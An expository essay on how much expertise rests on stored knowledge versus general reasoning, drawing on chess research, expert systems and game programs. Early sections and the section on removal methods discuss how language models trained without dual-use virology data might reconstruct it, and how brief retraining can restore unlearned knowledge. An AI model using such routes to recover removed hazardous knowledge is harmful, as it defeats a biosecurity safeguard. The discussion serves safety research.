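# Crystallized Knowledge and Fluid Reasoning as Sources of Expert Performance

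## Stored knowledge, general reasoning and the question of removal

Expert performance means reliably superior results on tasks that represent the real work of a field, such as diagnosing patients, designing bridges or playing tournament chess. The two main sources psychologists have proposed for it are the knowledge experts have stored in memory and a general ability to reason that would serve them in any field. The two are hard to separate in people because no experimenter can remove a surgeon's knowledge of anatomy and leave the surgeon's reasoning intact. Some developers of AI models have attempted something close to this with their models.

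Language models are programs that pick up most of what they know by learning to predict text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several on a collection from which they had first removed documents about specialist virology and other dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. An open-weight model's internal numbers are public, so anyone can download and modify it. A model that never learned dangerous material therefore looked safer than one taught to withhold it. OpenAI similarly filtered one open-weight model's training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the document accompanying the model (reported in Fortune, 2025).

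Reasoning may take a filtered model only part of the way to a specialist's answer. One question in the test that O'Brien and colleagues used is which viral vector, a virus adapted to carry genes into cells, works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells. A gene therapist would know the answer from memory. A filtered model may still retain relevant biology, such as that a membrane encloses the cell's nucleus, that this membrane breaks down when the cell divides, and that a virus may have to get its genes past it. A strong reasoner can work out from these facts what property the right vector must have, but not whether any particular virus has it.

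O'Brien and colleagues expected that it would be hard to elicit knowledge a model never acquired. But Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model may reconstruct a removed capability by combining the harmless knowledge it keeps. Which view is closer to the truth depends on how much of expert performance comes from stored knowledge and how much from general reasoning.

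### Measuring expert performance

Years of experience and professional reputation are poor stand-ins for expert performance, so researchers like fields that keep score. Chess is the favourite. Its Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength computed from game results. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

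E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player with a lead of 200 rating points has an expected score (E) of 0.76, or about three quarters of the available points, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After each game a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings react. Beating a much weaker opponent therefore raises a player's rating very little. Researchers can use the scale to compare very different handicaps in the same unit. If playing fast lowers a grandmaster's performance by 100 points, for example, they can compare that drop with the effect of another handicap. However, ratings are based only on results and don't show what produced them.

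### Fluid and crystallized ability

Fluid ability is the ability to solve new problems with little help from prior learning. Psychologists usually measure it with abstract puzzles. One test item listed in Warne's *In the Know* is the number series 5, 2, 9, 6, 13, followed by a blank. The solver has to notice that the numbers alternately fall by 3 and rise by 7, so the next is 10. The only schooling required is simple arithmetic. Crystallized ability is acquired general knowledge and verbal skill, and its tests are more like a quiz. Test takers might have to define "perturb" or, in an old item for American children, name the author of *Romeo and Juliet*, which they could not work out by reasoning if they had never heard of Shakespeare.

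The psychologist Raymond Cattell published the distinction in 1943. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) quotes his original definitions. Fluid ability was a general capacity to "discriminate and perceive relations between any fundaments, new or old", and it rose until adolescence and then slowly declined. Crystallized ability consisted of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". Fluid ability had built those habits, but they no longer needed insight to work. Cattell thought that every intelligence test measured a mixture of the two, and that the crystallized part determined the peaks of adult performance.

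Much of this came from Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist who had been testing patients after brain surgery. One 30-year-old man, whose right temporal lobe had been removed when he was 22, scored 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on language tests but below the mean on mazes and block puzzles. A single level of intelligence could hardly describe him. Hebb then proposed that a person may need intellectual power to produce a superior response for the first time, but not necessarily to keep producing it. Someone who loses knowledge may therefore struggle to rebuild it, because rebuilding requires that power again and it may have declined in the meantime. Most experts also learned most of what they know from teachers and books, rather than working it out unaided.

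In 1963 Cattell tested the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying the correlations among many tests. He found two general factors where earlier theorists had assumed one. His student John Horn added further broad abilities, including visual processing, memory and speed, and doubted that any single general intelligence stood above them. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which Warne calls the most common one among psychologists, keeps a range of broad abilities but puts a general factor back above them.

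Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018), in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*, report critics' objection that fluid ability is in practice almost the same thing as the general factor, and that crystallized ability adds little to it in explaining differences between people. They also point out that most fluid tests are timed, so an older person's low score may partly reflect slowness. These are serious problems for anyone who wants to rank people, but they matter less for the question of removal, which needs only the difference between handling an unfamiliar problem and having learned the answer.

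In Cattell's investment theory, people build crystallized ability by applying fluid ability to learning, so two equally able children who put their effort into different subjects will end up knowing different things. The evidence is mixed. *Fluid Intelligence and Competence Development in Secondary Schooling* cites large studies in which fluid ability helped explain pupils' gains over time as well as their level of achievement. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports conflicting findings. In one study, preschool children's executive function (roughly, control over attention and behaviour) predicted their vocabulary growth over the year, but vocabulary did not predict executive function. Other researchers found no effect of fluid ability on crystallized ability, or only an effect in the opposite direction. In the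 rival mutualism model, abilities help one another grow. If that is right, a learner denied some body of knowledge may also end up reasoning a little worse, so the effects of removing knowledge would go beyond the loss of the facts themselves.

### Why a vocabulary test misses a surgeon's knowledge

Cattell's definition mentioned habits in "a particular field", but the usual tests of crystallized ability leave particular fields out. Ackerman and Beier, in *Trait Complexes, Cognitive Investment, and Domain Knowledge*, explain that designers of general ability tests deliberately sample very broadly and choose content unrelated to anyone's expertise. An expert chef and an expert chemist therefore get little help from their training on these tests, although a graduate examination in chemistry would easily tell the two apart.

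Schoolchildren can take the same test of stored knowledge because they share a curriculum. Adults go on to learn different things, so a single test for all of them has to rely on what they once had in common, which is mostly vocabulary and general information. A surgeon and a bridge engineer can get the same score on such a test even though neither could do the other's job.

Ackerman (2000), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge as the "Dark Matter" of Adult Intelligence*, gave 228 educated adults aged 21 to 62 a wide range of knowledge tests along with traditional tests of fluid and crystallized intelligence, to measure some of what the traditional tests leave out. The middle-aged adults knew more than the younger ones in many domains. In an earlier study of 135 adults, which Ackerman and Beier summarize, general intelligence partly predicted scores on twenty tests of academic and technical knowledge,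 and verbal or crystallized ability predicted them especially well. Even so, a study that finds a correlation between vocabulary and success at work has not measured what the workers know about their jobs, so domain knowledge should be considered separately from fluid and crystallized ability.

### Kinds of domain knowledge

Domain knowledge is what a person or model has learned about one field, and it takes several forms. A surgeon who removes gallbladders knows facts, such as where the artery to the gallbladder usually runs. *Occupational knowledge* calls such knowledge declarative, because people can state it, and includes in it everything from the names of tools to an understanding of how a process works. The surgeon also knows procedures, such as what to clip first and what to check before cutting. The surgeon recognizes patterns too, and can see at a glance that an inflamed duct looks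 wrong before listing any reasons. Psychologists use the word "chunk" for a familiar pattern that memory stores and recognizes as one unit. Finally, the surgeon has tacit skill, which is know-how that its holders have not written down and perhaps cannot, such as how hard one can pull on tissue before it tears.

Tests measure some of these forms of knowledge better than others. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and the troubleshooting of experiments, and virology experts developed and reviewed its questions. It is therefore much closer to practical work than a quiz on definitions. Of its 279 questions, 172 require images, which suggests that much laboratory know-how is visual. But once an expert has turned know-how into a question with a written answer, it is no longer wholly tacit. The same limit applies to language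 models, because a developer can filter out only what somebody wrote down, and a model trained on text never learned how the tissue feels.

Knowledge in any of these forms can be derivable or contingent. A person who lacks derivable knowledge can work it out by thought alone from rules or facts they still hold. Contingent knowledge concerns how the world happens to be, and a person can get it only from observation, experiment or a source.

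Reasoning can replace some forgotten knowledge but not all of it, as a steel beam can illustrate. Suppose an engineer has forgotten the formula for the greatest bending moment (the turning effect that tends to bend the beam) in a beam of length L that rests on a support at each end and carries an even load of w per metre. The total load is wL, so each support pushes up with wL/2. At the middle of the beam, the push from one support has a turning effect of wL/2 × L/2, or wL²/4. The load on that half acts in the opposite direction, as if concentrated L/4 from the middle, so it subtracts wL/2 × L/4, or wL²/8. That leaves wL²/8, which is the formula in the handbook. If the engineer has also forgotten how much stress this grade of steel can bear before it bends permanently, reasoning can't supply the figure, and somebody has to pull a sample in a testing machine or look up the result of an earlier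 test.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between "axioms", the facts and assumptions a model holds, and "theorems", which follow from them. In its toy example, a cat is a thing with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped thing that gallops. A developer who deletes the concept of a tiger leaves "big" and "striped" in place because the concept of a zebra needs them. A user can then describe a tiger in those terms, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to delete the shared concepts, which would damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

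Rederiving knowledge is easier in this example than it would be for most expertise, because the example reduces the concept of a tiger to a definition that the user supplies. Where tigers live and what they eat cannot be deduced from their stripes and size.

Knowledge may also be derivable in principle but too hard to derive in practice. The best move in any chess position follows from the rules, yet in most positions that matter nobody can calculate it from the rules alone. The practical effect of removing knowledge therefore depends on how much a reasoner can derive from what remains in the time available.

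### Two routes to removal

Knowledge removal means making an AI model lack chosen knowledge. One method is filtering, in which developers take the relevant documents out of the data before training. In the two-stage version of O'Brien and colleagues' filter, a keyword list flags documents with two or more suspect terms, and a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, selects which of those to drop. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. Another method is unlearning, in which developers alter a trained model so that it no longer shows the knowledge in a sample of text, while trying to leave everything else intact. They might train the model to predict that text badly, or prune the parameters that seem to encode it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining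 Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) also describes a method that steers the unwanted knowledge into a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can cut that part out before release.

Filtering the training data makes for a cleaner experiment than unlearning. An unlearned model may still contain the knowledge in suppressed form, and Maiwald and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of further training can bring it back. Such a recovery would be easy to mistake for rederivation. Filtering is also imperfect, because a classifier will miss some documents. Neither method prevents a user from pasting in the missing text, so researchers distinguish closed-book tests, which a model takes from memory alone, from open-book tests, which supply the relevant documents.

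### Three hypotheses about missing knowledge

If someone could remove a good engineer's knowledge of structural engineering but leave their school physics, mathematics and natural reasoning ability intact, the effect on the engineer's work would depend on how much it had relied on the removed knowledge.

If expertise is mostly stored knowledge, an engineer works by recognizing problems and retrieving answers, and removing that knowledge would make performance collapse. Extra time would help very little, because there would be nothing left to retrieve, and a brilliant engineer would afterward do about as badly as an ordinary one.

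If expertise is mostly general reasoning, stored knowledge mainly saves time. Without it, the engineer slows down and makes some early mistakes, but works the formulas out again and recovers. Scores on tests of fluid ability should then predict who recovers best. Barez and colleagues' warning about recombined knowledge is most worrying if this hypothesis is true.

Another possibility is that experts' reasoning itself depends on stored knowledge. The engineer recognizes at once what kind of structure this is, which loads matter and which kinds of failure to rule out, and reasons from there. Horn came to a similar view late in life. With Hiromi Masunaga, he described a form of deductive reasoning that experts develop within their own field and that differs from fluid ability. On this hypothesis, removing the knowledge also removes much of the reasoning. Performance falls towards that of an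 able novice, an intelligent person new to the field, and then recovers only as far as the missing knowledge can be derived. The engineer can derive the bending formula again, but not the strength of the steel or how similar beams have failed.

The size of the first drop is weak evidence for choosing among these explanations, since the storage hypothesis and the knowledge-based reasoning hypothesis both predict a large one. Better evidence comes from seeing how the person or model performs with plenty of time, and whether an able novice does equally well with the same time. Separate scores for derivable and contingent questions would help most, and would also expose a faulty removal. A model that names the strength of a particular steel with no source to consult has probably retained the number or guessed it. The answer may also differ by field, since mathematics and chess are almost entirely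 derivable in principle, while medicine and virology contain many facts that nobody could have predicted.

Evidence about human experts has to come from situations in which their knowledge is missing or useless for reasons other than deliberate removal. A chess master may face randomly placed pieces, or a specialist may face a problem from a neighbouring specialty. Age and brain injury impair some abilities and spare others. Weapons scientists have had to work without their predecessors' know-how. None of these situations removes only knowledge. An injured expert may also be slower and more tired, and a weapons programme that has lost its know-how has usually lost people and equipment too.

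## Theories and computer models of how stored patterns and search share the work

By about 1970, psychologists were building computer models of chess players that chose moves using both learned patterns and search, which means working through possible moves and their consequences. The theories behind these models differ on how much each contributes. A programmer can remove the patterns from a model and leave the rest running, which nobody can do with a human expert. The effect depends on how much the player relied on the patterns, because one that relied mainly on search could still play reasonably well without them.

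### Chunking theory

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. World-class grandmasters chose better moves than strong club players, but they looked about as far ahead and examined about as many positions. They stood out in how well they remembered a position after seeing it for a few seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, explained this memory advantage by proposing that players store pieces in groups, called chunks. Masters, like everyone else, can hold only a handful of items in short-term memory, but each item can be a whole chunk. If a master has room for five chunks and remembers 20 pieces, each chunk must hold about four pieces.

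Most of these groups are ordinary. Chase and Simon sorted 77 chunks from the one master they tested, and 60 belonged to three familiar types: pawn chains, castled kings (a king sheltering behind its pawns near the corner) and clusters of pieces of the same colour.

*Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) describes how, according to the theory, a chess player gets from a glance at the board to a move. The player looks at a piece and mentally sorts it and its neighbours through a discrimination net, a branching series of tests like the key a botanist uses to identify a plant. One test might check for a white king on g1, and the next for a white pawn on g2. Each test takes about 10 milliseconds. If the pieces match a stored pattern, or chunk, the tests lead to it in a fraction of a second, and a pointer to the chunk goes into short-term memory, which holds about seven such pointers.

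The chunk then brings a move to mind, because long-term memory stores it as the "if" half of a rule whose "then" half is an action. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, give the example of an isolated pawn, which has no friendly pawn on the columns beside it. A player who recognizes one knows at once that the square in front of it is a good place for a knight. The player tries the move in the "mind's eye", an internal picture of the board, and the altered picture goes back through the net. New chunks bring to mind the opponent's reply, then the answer to that reply, and so on. In this theory, search is largely recognition repeated on imagined positions.

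Without the net, the player would still know how the pieces move. But short-term memory would hold about seven single pieces instead of seven groups, and no candidate moves would come to mind. The player would have to work through far more moves while holding less of the board in memory. Chunking theory is therefore a version of the hypothesis that experts' reasoning depends on stored knowledge.

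### How many chunks a master needs

In 1973 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin put part of the theory into a program called MAPP. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the program picked a conspicuous piece, tried to recognize the cluster around it and stored a symbol for the chunk. It repeated this until it ran out of conspicuous pieces or had seven chunks, then rebuilt the position from the symbols.

MAPP remembered positions better than a Class A player (a good amateur) but not as well as a master, and Gobet notes that it placed the same groups of pieces as people did. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its scores that it would need 10,000 to 100,000 patterns to match the best players. Later writers usually quote 50,000.

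The range is so wide partly for a mathematical reason. In a later simulation, Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, found that the percentage of pieces a program recalled grew with the logarithm of the number of patterns (N) in its net:

recall = a + b × log N

If the logarithm is to base 10, each tenfold increase in patterns adds b percentage points to recall. An estimate of the number of patterns based on a master's recall will therefore be wrong by a factor of ten for every b points of error in the recall score.

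The psychologist Dennis Holding thought that about 2,500 chunks might be enough. He suggested that players could store a pattern in abstract form and use it for either colour and anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon objected that moving a pattern changes what it means. On an otherwise empty board, a white bishop on e3, defended by a pawn on d2, can reach nine squares. If the pair is moved to h7 and g6, near the corner, the bishop can reach only one.

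Gobet and Simon also tested the idea with a program that learned patterns on exact squares from several thousand grandmaster positions, building nets of up to 70,000 patterns. Averaged across nets of different sizes, the program recalled 65 per cent of the pieces in normal positions but only 53 per cent after they swapped left and right. It was bound to do worse on the mirrored positions because they had designed it to store exact squares. Human players provide better evidence, because they also did worse on mirrored positions, even though mirroring kept all the attacks and defences between the pieces. Much of what players know must therefore concern particular places on the board, and that requires a large store of patterns.

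Later simulations raised the estimate, which Gobet and Charness (2006), in *Expertise in Chess*, put at 300,000 or more for a grandmaster. But these estimates come from programs that remember positions, and MAPP never chose a move. In 1994, Gobet and a colleague described a program that chose moves by pattern recognition alone, but Gobet and Charness call it a first step rather than a theory of how people solve problems. The figure of 50,000 is best read as an estimate of what it takes to remember a board like a master, since playing at that level may take more, or different, knowledge.

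The time needed to learn the chunks also suggests that stored patterns alone don't make a master. In the theory, storing a new chunk takes about eight seconds, so 50,000 would take 400,000 seconds, or roughly 111 hours, but Simon and Chase thought that mastery took at least ten years. Forgetting and relearning add time, but Gobet points out that players must also learn which moves and plans go with the patterns and build the links between them, which may take most of the effort.

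### Templates and long-term working memory

The original theory had particular trouble explaining how players could still recall a position after an interruption that should have emptied their short-term memory. They had to be storing the position somewhere more durable, and in less than eight seconds per chunk.

Gobet and Simon's solution was the template, a chunk that has developed slots. Its core is a large group of pieces that stays much the same across positions of the same type. The slots can hold details that vary, such as the square a particular rook is on, as well as likely moves and plans. Filling a slot takes about a second or less. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players’ Thinking Revisited*, gives the example of the Panov attack, a well-known opening. A player who has studied it may have a template for the position it leads to after 20 moves, with a link to another template for a type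 of endgame that often follows. The player can then plan how to get from one to the other without working out each move in between. According to *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, templates can also fill in parts of an imagined position as it fades from the mind's eye.

In their 1995 theory of long-term working memory, Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed instead that experts learn to hold information temporarily in long-term memory, where most people would use short-term memory. They do this partly with a retrieval structure, a set of mental addresses prepared in advance. Someone who memorizes a shopping list by imagining each item in a different room of a house is using the rooms as addresses. For a chess player, the addresses would be the 64 squares of the board. Experts also connect new information to what they already know about similar cases,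 which gives them more ways to retrieve it.

Gobet doubts that the squares can serve as the retrieval structure. A player who filed all 32 pieces during a five-second view would have about 160 milliseconds for each, whereas the other experts in Ericsson's studies, such as people who memorize strings of digits, needed at least a second per item. Filing whole patterns instead of pieces would solve the timing problem, but then pattern recognition would explain most of the feat and the retrieval structure would add little. Gobet helped create the rival template theory, so he is not a neutral judge, but his objection about timing seems strong.

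Both theories imply that removing an expert's knowledge would also remove the expert's large working memory, because that memory is learned and works only on material from the field. An engineer who lost their knowledge of structures could no longer keep a complicated structure in mind while thinking about it, even if their memory for other things was good.

### Holding's case for search

Holding gave thinking ahead a much bigger role. In his theory, SEEK (search, evaluation and knowledge), masters search more and better than weaker players, judge the positions they reach more accurately, and know more. Much of that knowledge is general. A master remembers the gist of a position, as a set of themes or a departure from some prototype, but little of its exact layout. On this view, a master who lost thousands of specific patterns but kept the general principles should still be able to calculate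 well.

Holding complained that chunking theory explained only the first step. Patterns on the board might suggest a move, but the master also has to deal with positions several moves ahead. Gobet and Simon reply that Chase and Simon had always applied recognition to imagined positions as well, and they quote the original: "These patterns in turn will suggest new moves, and the search continues." They accept that the theory had made chunks too small and long-term storage too slow, which are the faults that templates correct. They object that Holding never specified how SEEK works. A master playing fast chess finds a goal almost immediately and ignores most of the legal moves, and SEEK contains no mechanism for either.

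Holding was right that better players look further ahead, at least up to a point. Among 48 Swiss players in Gobet's study, the average depth of search rose from 2.9 turns in the weakest group to 5.0 among the masters, counting each side's move as a turn. Two turns is a small difference between an ordinary club player and a master, though. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) discusses more recent work by van Opheusden and colleagues, who found that people searched deeper as they improved at a new and fairly simple board game.

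Gobet proposes that patterns affect search in two opposite ways. They help a player find moves quickly and so look further in the same time, but they also help the player judge who stands better and so stop sooner. A Class A player, rather than a master, searched the deepest line in the study, 23 turns. He apparently couldn't judge the positions along the way and kept going until he reached a very simple endgame. A master who lost the patterns might also search further than before and play worse.

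### When more search can replace lost patterns

The number of lines a player has to consider grows very quickly with depth. With b moves to consider at each turn, looking d turns ahead means b^d lines. Suppose there are 35 legal moves at every turn and the player wants to look four turns ahead, two for each side:

35⁴ = 1,500,625

If stored patterns leave only three candidates at each turn, the number is

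3⁴ = 81

Gobet and Charness say that masters can usually narrow the choice to three or four plausible moves. They also cite an estimate that moderately skilled players generate about four moves a minute when analysing a position. At that rate, counting only one new move for each line, 81 lines would take about 20 minutes, and all 1.5 million lines would take 260 days of nonstop analysis.

Extra time is therefore a poor substitute for stored patterns in a human player. A player who considers b candidate moves each turn and has time to examine n lines can look log n / log b turns ahead. With time for 100 lines, a player whose patterns narrow the choice to three candidates can look 4.2 turns ahead, while a player without patterns who considers 35 can look only 1.3 turns ahead. Giving the player without patterns ten times as long adds only about two thirds of a turn.

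Choosing candidates by pattern can leave out the best move, which an exhaustive search never does. If the three candidates include the best move nine times out of ten, and the chances are independent from turn to turn, this selective search keeps the best line through all four turns only about two times in three.

Computers can search on a scale that people can't. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined hundreds of millions of positions a second, so it could have examined 1.5 million lines in about a hundredth of a second. Programs of this type use very little chess knowledge to judge the positions they reach. Gobet and Charness conclude that more search can make up for less knowledge, and the reverse, with people relying more on knowledge and programs more on search.

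But this trade depends on having the complete rules. The rules of chess determine every legal move, the resulting position, and who has won, so a program can simulate any line correctly without knowing anything else about chess. Medicine has no such rules. A doctor who has forgotten what a drug does to a patient with failing kidneys can't find out by imagining the prescription and its consequences, because predicting those consequences requires the forgotten knowledge. Thinking longer would produce more possible outcomes without giving the doctor a better reason to believe any of them.

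Many fields lie between the two. An engineer can use physics to compare a thousand designs for a frame, but not to find the strength of the steel. More search can make up for lost patterns only to the extent that the remaining knowledge is enough to simulate the problem.

### A medical program without its medicine

In the 1970s, developers at Stanford did something close to removing the knowledge from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues had built the system, MYCIN, to advise doctors on which bacteria were likely to be causing a serious infection and which antibiotics to give. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. A rule might link a bacterium's shape and the way it took up a stain to its probable identity. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, did the reasoning. It started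 from a possible conclusion, searched for rules that could support it, and checked their conditions, prompting the doctor for any missing information.

William van Melle removed the medical rules from MYCIN and kept the engine that applied them. The resulting program, EMYCIN (for "empty" or "essential" MYCIN), couldn't diagnose anything by itself. Adding rules about breathing tests produced PUFF, which interpreted measurements of lung function, and adding rules about structural analysis produced SACON, which advised engineers on how to use a complicated analysis program.

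EMYCIN's engine was general enough to serve three quite different fields, but the expertise was in the rules. Without rules, its method of reasoning was worthless, as the storage hypothesis predicts. EMYCIN is an extreme case, though, because it had no basic biology to fall back on and could only apply rules that someone had given it. An intelligent person who had forgotten medicine would still know a good deal about bodies and could form new hypotheses. EMYCIN therefore doesn't show how far a much better reasoner would get with general knowledge.

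### Game programs with and without search

With newer game programs, researchers can switch off the search and keep the patterns. According to DeepMind (2017), AlphaGo Zero learned Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory, starting with no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its neural network, which takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The network suggests moves and judges positions, roughly as templates do in Gobet's account.

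The search uses both outputs. At each imagined position, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move. P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The program tries probable moves early, but the bonus U shrinks with each visit, so the program keeps trying a move only if it leads to good positions. Patterns guide the search at every step, much as Chase and Simon supposed they do in people.

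The trained network played very strongly from stored patterns alone, and search made it far stronger. When Silver and colleagues had the network play its most probable move every time, without search, its Elo rating was 3,055. That was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that had used search to beat the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, the rating rose to 5,185. The Elo formula predicts that, with a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would score about one point in every 210,000 games against the version with search, though the formula is hardly reliable at that distance.

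Search without learned patterns did badly. The program ran 1,600 simulations for each move from the start of training, but its play was random because the network guiding the search was random. A search designed to work without a network, by playing each line out to the end, would have started at a better level. After three hours of training, the program was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner. The same amount of search produced much better play once the program had patterns to direct it.

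AlphaGo Zero is another example of rederivation. After each game against itself, the program adjusted its network to better predict the moves its search had favored and the game's winner, which made later searches stronger. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored variations that had been unknown. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

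By then it had played 4.9 million games, which would take a person playing ten a day more than 1,300 years. The rules also gave every game a definite result, and a doctor trying to rediscover medicine would have nothing comparable. The experiment shows that a reasoner can recover an entire body of expert knowledge, and go beyond it, when it has a perfect simulator and can make millions of attempts.

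In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a program could play chess without search. They took ten million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to score the legal moves in each position. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict these scores, of which there were about 15 billion. To choose a move, the program predicts a score for every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

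The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess at blitz, a fast form of chess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues aren't sure why. People may resign lost games that programs would keep playing, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, or programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

The network must have stored knowledge general enough to apply to positions it had not seen. Almost every new game soon reaches a board that was not in the training data. About 99 per cent of the starting boards in its test puzzles were not in that data either, yet it solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles.

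The program also relied on some search. In overwhelmingly winning positions it tended to switch from one plan to another, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among its top moves. The network may also do something like search internally, since each additional layer allows another step of calculation. When the team compared small networks with the same number of parameters, one with 16 layers solved 81 per cent of a set of puzzles and one with two layers solved 55 per cent, although one with four layers did worse than either.

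Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which can both play with or without search. AlphaZero is a later DeepMind program that applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project built on the same approach. The table shows their ratings when they used only the network that evaluates positions and when they added a search of 400 simulations.

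| Program | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |

A player rated 440 points lower can expect to score only about 7 per cent, so search still mattered a great deal. The gains were smaller than the 2,130 points in Go, but they are hard to compare because the games, the amounts of search and the ways of using the network all differed. Leela's network was also stronger without search than the one Ruoss and colleagues had trained. They report that ChessFormer, a newer 2024 design from the Leela project, outperformed their networks at a similar size while using less computation.

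Their own network finished about 400 points below the Stockfish setting whose scores it was trained on. It still learned much of what Stockfish finds by searching, and it can play quickly because Stockfish did that searching beforehand. Producing the scores would have taken a single processor about 24 years. Human players get a similar benefit from opening books and other people's analysis, and a player who lost that knowledge would have to redo the work at about four moves a minute.

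## Experiments on how chess players remember positions and choose moves

Experimenters can test these theories on human players by giving a master a board with few familiar patterns and measuring how much of the master's advantage remains. They can also shorten the time for each move until there is little room for search, and measure how well the player does mostly by recognition. Neither method separates recognition from search as completely as switching off the search in a Go program, because people always keep some of the ability the experimenter is trying to remove.

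### De Groot's players thinking aloud

In his think-aloud study, de Groot compared five grandmasters with five players at expert level, one step below master, and found little difference in how deeply they searched. Gobet and Charness note that the grandmasters did think of moves faster, reach a decision sooner and spend more of their time on lines that mattered. De Groot said that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

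Holding objected that ten players were too few to reveal a difference in search, and Gobet's larger Swiss study later found a small one. Neil Charness, a psychologist who studied chess and ageing, suggested that depth of search increases up to expert level and then stays about the same. He also followed one Canadian player for nine years, during which the player's rating rose from about 1600 to 2300. By the Elo formula, the player would by then have scored about 98 per cent against his earlier self, yet Charness found no significant increase in how far ahead he looked. One player can't settle the matter, and he may have searched more accurately without searching deeper.

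### Recall of game positions and random positions

In de Groot's memory test, masters and grandmasters could typically put back 23 or 24 of 25 pieces after seeing a position for a few seconds, while weaker players could put back only about half. If this is because strong players simply have good memories, they should also remember pieces placed on the board at random.

Chase and Simon tested how well a master, a Class A player and a beginner remembered chess positions. Each looked at a board for five seconds and then reconstructed it from memory. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four. In endgames, with 12 to 15 pieces, the scores were about eight, seven and four. Chase and Simon then put the pieces from real positions on random squares. The master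 placed about two correctly, the Class A player two or three, and the beginner three.

The master had done worse on real positions than de Groot's masters, and complained that some of the positions looked "unreasonable" or caught the game in the middle of an exchange. Chase and Simon therefore tested all three players on nine quieter positions from a book of master games. The master's score rose to 81 per cent, against 49 per cent for the Class A player and 33 per cent for the beginner. The master recognized the actual game in four of the nine cases, always within a second, but scored almost the same on those four (83 per cent) as on the other five (79 per cent). The master apparently relied on knowledge of common arrangements of pieces rather than memory of particular games.

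When Chase and Simon scrambled the pieces on the board, the master in their study remembered the positions no better than a beginner. Scrambling the board is about as close as a human experiment comes to removing a master's chunks. Chase and Simon tested only three players, so they could easily have missed a small advantage for the master, but for years textbooks reported that experts lose their whole advantage on random material.

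Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them, and Chase and Simon's was the exception. If skill made no difference and each experiment were a coin toss, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of

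(13 + 1) / 2¹³ = 0.0017

Stronger players had a small advantage in recalling random boards. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about one more piece from a random board, but about five more from a game position. Scrambling the pieces therefore removed about four fifths of the stronger players' advantage in recall.

Experts in chess and other fields tend to remember even random material from their own field better than novices do. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) reviews studies in which people tried to remember shuffled chess pieces, bridge hands, musical notes, lines of computer code and other material. Experts did better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. In the 28 samples with enough data, the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, so expertise accounted for about 17 per cent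 of the variation in scores. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the correlation to 0.29, or about 8 per cent of the variation.

Sala and Gobet take experts' better recall of shuffled boards as evidence for chunks, or familiar groups of pieces. A shuffled board has no overall plan or structure to grasp, so an expert who remembered only the gist of positions should have no advantage. But a few familiar groups will appear by chance, and the player who knows the most patterns will recognize the most of them. The simulated player that Gobet and Simon trained on grandmaster games also recalled random boards slightly better as it learned more patterns, although it never recalled more than about 23 per cent of the pieces.

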